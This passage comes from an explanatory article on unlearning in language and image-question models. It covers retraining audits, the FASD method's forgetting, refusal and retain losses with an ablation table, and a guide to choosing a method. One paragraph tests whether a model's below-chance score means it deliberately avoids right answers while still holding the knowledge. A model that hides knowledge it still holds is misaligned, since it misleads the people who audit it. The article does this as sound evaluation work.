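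They also retrained the model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. After one pass over the forgotten text, its score on knowledge of the books rose from 0 to 15.7, compared with 58.3 before unlearning. The score rose to 30.1 with the best of the other methods and to 46.1 with NPO. This is encouraging, but unlike Deeb and Roger's audit, the test retrained the model on the same text it then asked about, so we can't tell how much of the 15.7 came from knowledge that had survived unlearning. For now, the evidence shows that the suppression extends to the weights and is harder to reverse than with the other methods, but not that the knowledge has been removed.

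### Separate losses for forgetting and refusing

The most direct way to combine the two is to train forgetting and refusal at the same time, with a separate loss for each. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, using a method called FASD (forget-aware self-distillation).

The forgetting loss applies NPO only to the words that carry the fact. In "Ilse Varnholt's mother kept a lighthouse", it would act on "lighthouse" and leave the rest alone:

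$$L_{\text{span}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in S}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions that contain the fact, and $q$ includes the image. The model receives the true preceding words at each of these positions, so the loss, unlike plain refusal training, still trains its prediction of "lighthouse" even when it would have refused at the first word.

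For the refusal loss, the model writes eight replies to each question. A frozen copy of the original model, told that it has no information about the person, then provides the probabilities for the model to imitate at each token. The copy tends to complete an answer that a reply has already begun, so the method sets the probability of the target words to zero before the model learns from the copy. A third loss protects other knowledge in a similar way, using a copy that has been given the correct answer.

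Chen and colleagues tested FASD on MLLMU-Bench, a collection of photographs and biographies of invented people. They first fine-tuned each model on this collection. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B after it had unlearned 5% of the people. For the second column, the model had to choose a letter, so it could not refuse.

| Version | Forgotten people, refusal allowed | Forgotten people, refusal disallowed | Retained people | Retained questions refused |
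|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 64.2% | 59.8% | – |
| FASD | 5.0% | 15.8% | 62.3% | 1.2% |
| Without the forgetting loss | 42.5% | 50.0% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Without the refusal loss | 53.3% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Without blocking the target words | 16.7% | 21.7% | 57.0% | 0.4% |
| Without the retain loss | 3.3% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

For comparison, the original model, when prompted to reply "I don't know," got no questions right if it could refuse but 43.3% right if it couldn't. The second column is needed because it can reveal knowledge that refusals hide.

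FASD's 15.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the options in four different orders, and average accuracy was 27.7%. They also tried always choosing the option that the model ranked first, second, third or last. The best of these rules scored 30.0%, which is not reliably better than chance on 120 questions, so on the original images the model's ranking revealed almost nothing about the right answer.

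Other results make it unlikely that the knowledge was removed. The forgetting loss is meant to remove it, but training without the refusal loss left accuracy at 58.3%, only six points lower than before unlearning. The low score appears only when both losses are used, and we don't know why.

Much of the information came back when the questions were reworded and the photographs altered, so the method isn't enough for someone who wants a model to forget them. Accuracy on this harder test was 40.0%, compared with 60.8% before unlearning, even though the model could refuse to answer. In free-text answers, the word overlap with the true answers fell only from 0.35 to 0.33. Accuracy was 3.9% when just the questions were reworded, so the altered images probably brought the information back. Unlearning worked much better on the smaller Qwen model, whose multiple-choice accuracy on this test was 7.5%,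 but it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's only from 41.7% to 35.8%.

Chen and colleagues didn't test retraining, and the model learned the facts through fine-tuning, which may make them easier to forget than facts learned in pretraining. FASD also trains only LoRA's added weights, so a developer has to merge these into the model before releasing it. Otherwise, anyone could switch them off and recover the original model.

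### Choosing a method

The choice depends most on who has access to the weights. If users can only send prompts, a combined method can protect better than refusal alone. If the weights are public, it is safer to keep the material out of the model, because none of these methods has passed a retraining audit that tests facts left out of the retraining. The advice below on released weights and deletion requests is a judgement based on the retraining results, since nobody has tested these combinations in those settings.

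A model that refuses questions about someone who requested deletion should also refuse, in the same way, questions about private people it has never encountered. Otherwise, the refusal could draw attention to the person who made the request (the Streisand effect).

| Purpose | Who can reach the weights | Method | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disclosure | Only the developer | Distinguishable Deletion, or FASD if the model takes images | No leak under any wording, language or attack prompt; multiple choice with refusal disallowed; altered images; few refusals on neighbouring questions |
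| Deletion request | Only the developer | Retraining without the data if the law requires erasure; otherwise refusals that give no reason | The same refusals for unknown private people; comparison with a retain model on invented people; retraining audit before any claim of removal |
| Hazardous knowledge | Only the developer | RMU or BLUR, then ReVa | Multiple-choice accuracy near chance; jailbreaks; several rounds of follow-up questions; normal replies to harmless instructions |
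| Preventing disclosure or deletion request | Anyone | Retraining without the data before release | A search for remaining copies of the data; retraining audit |
| Hazardous knowledge | Anyone | Leaving the material out of the original training, or not releasing the weights | Retraining audit; the forgetting tests again after ordinary fine-tuning |
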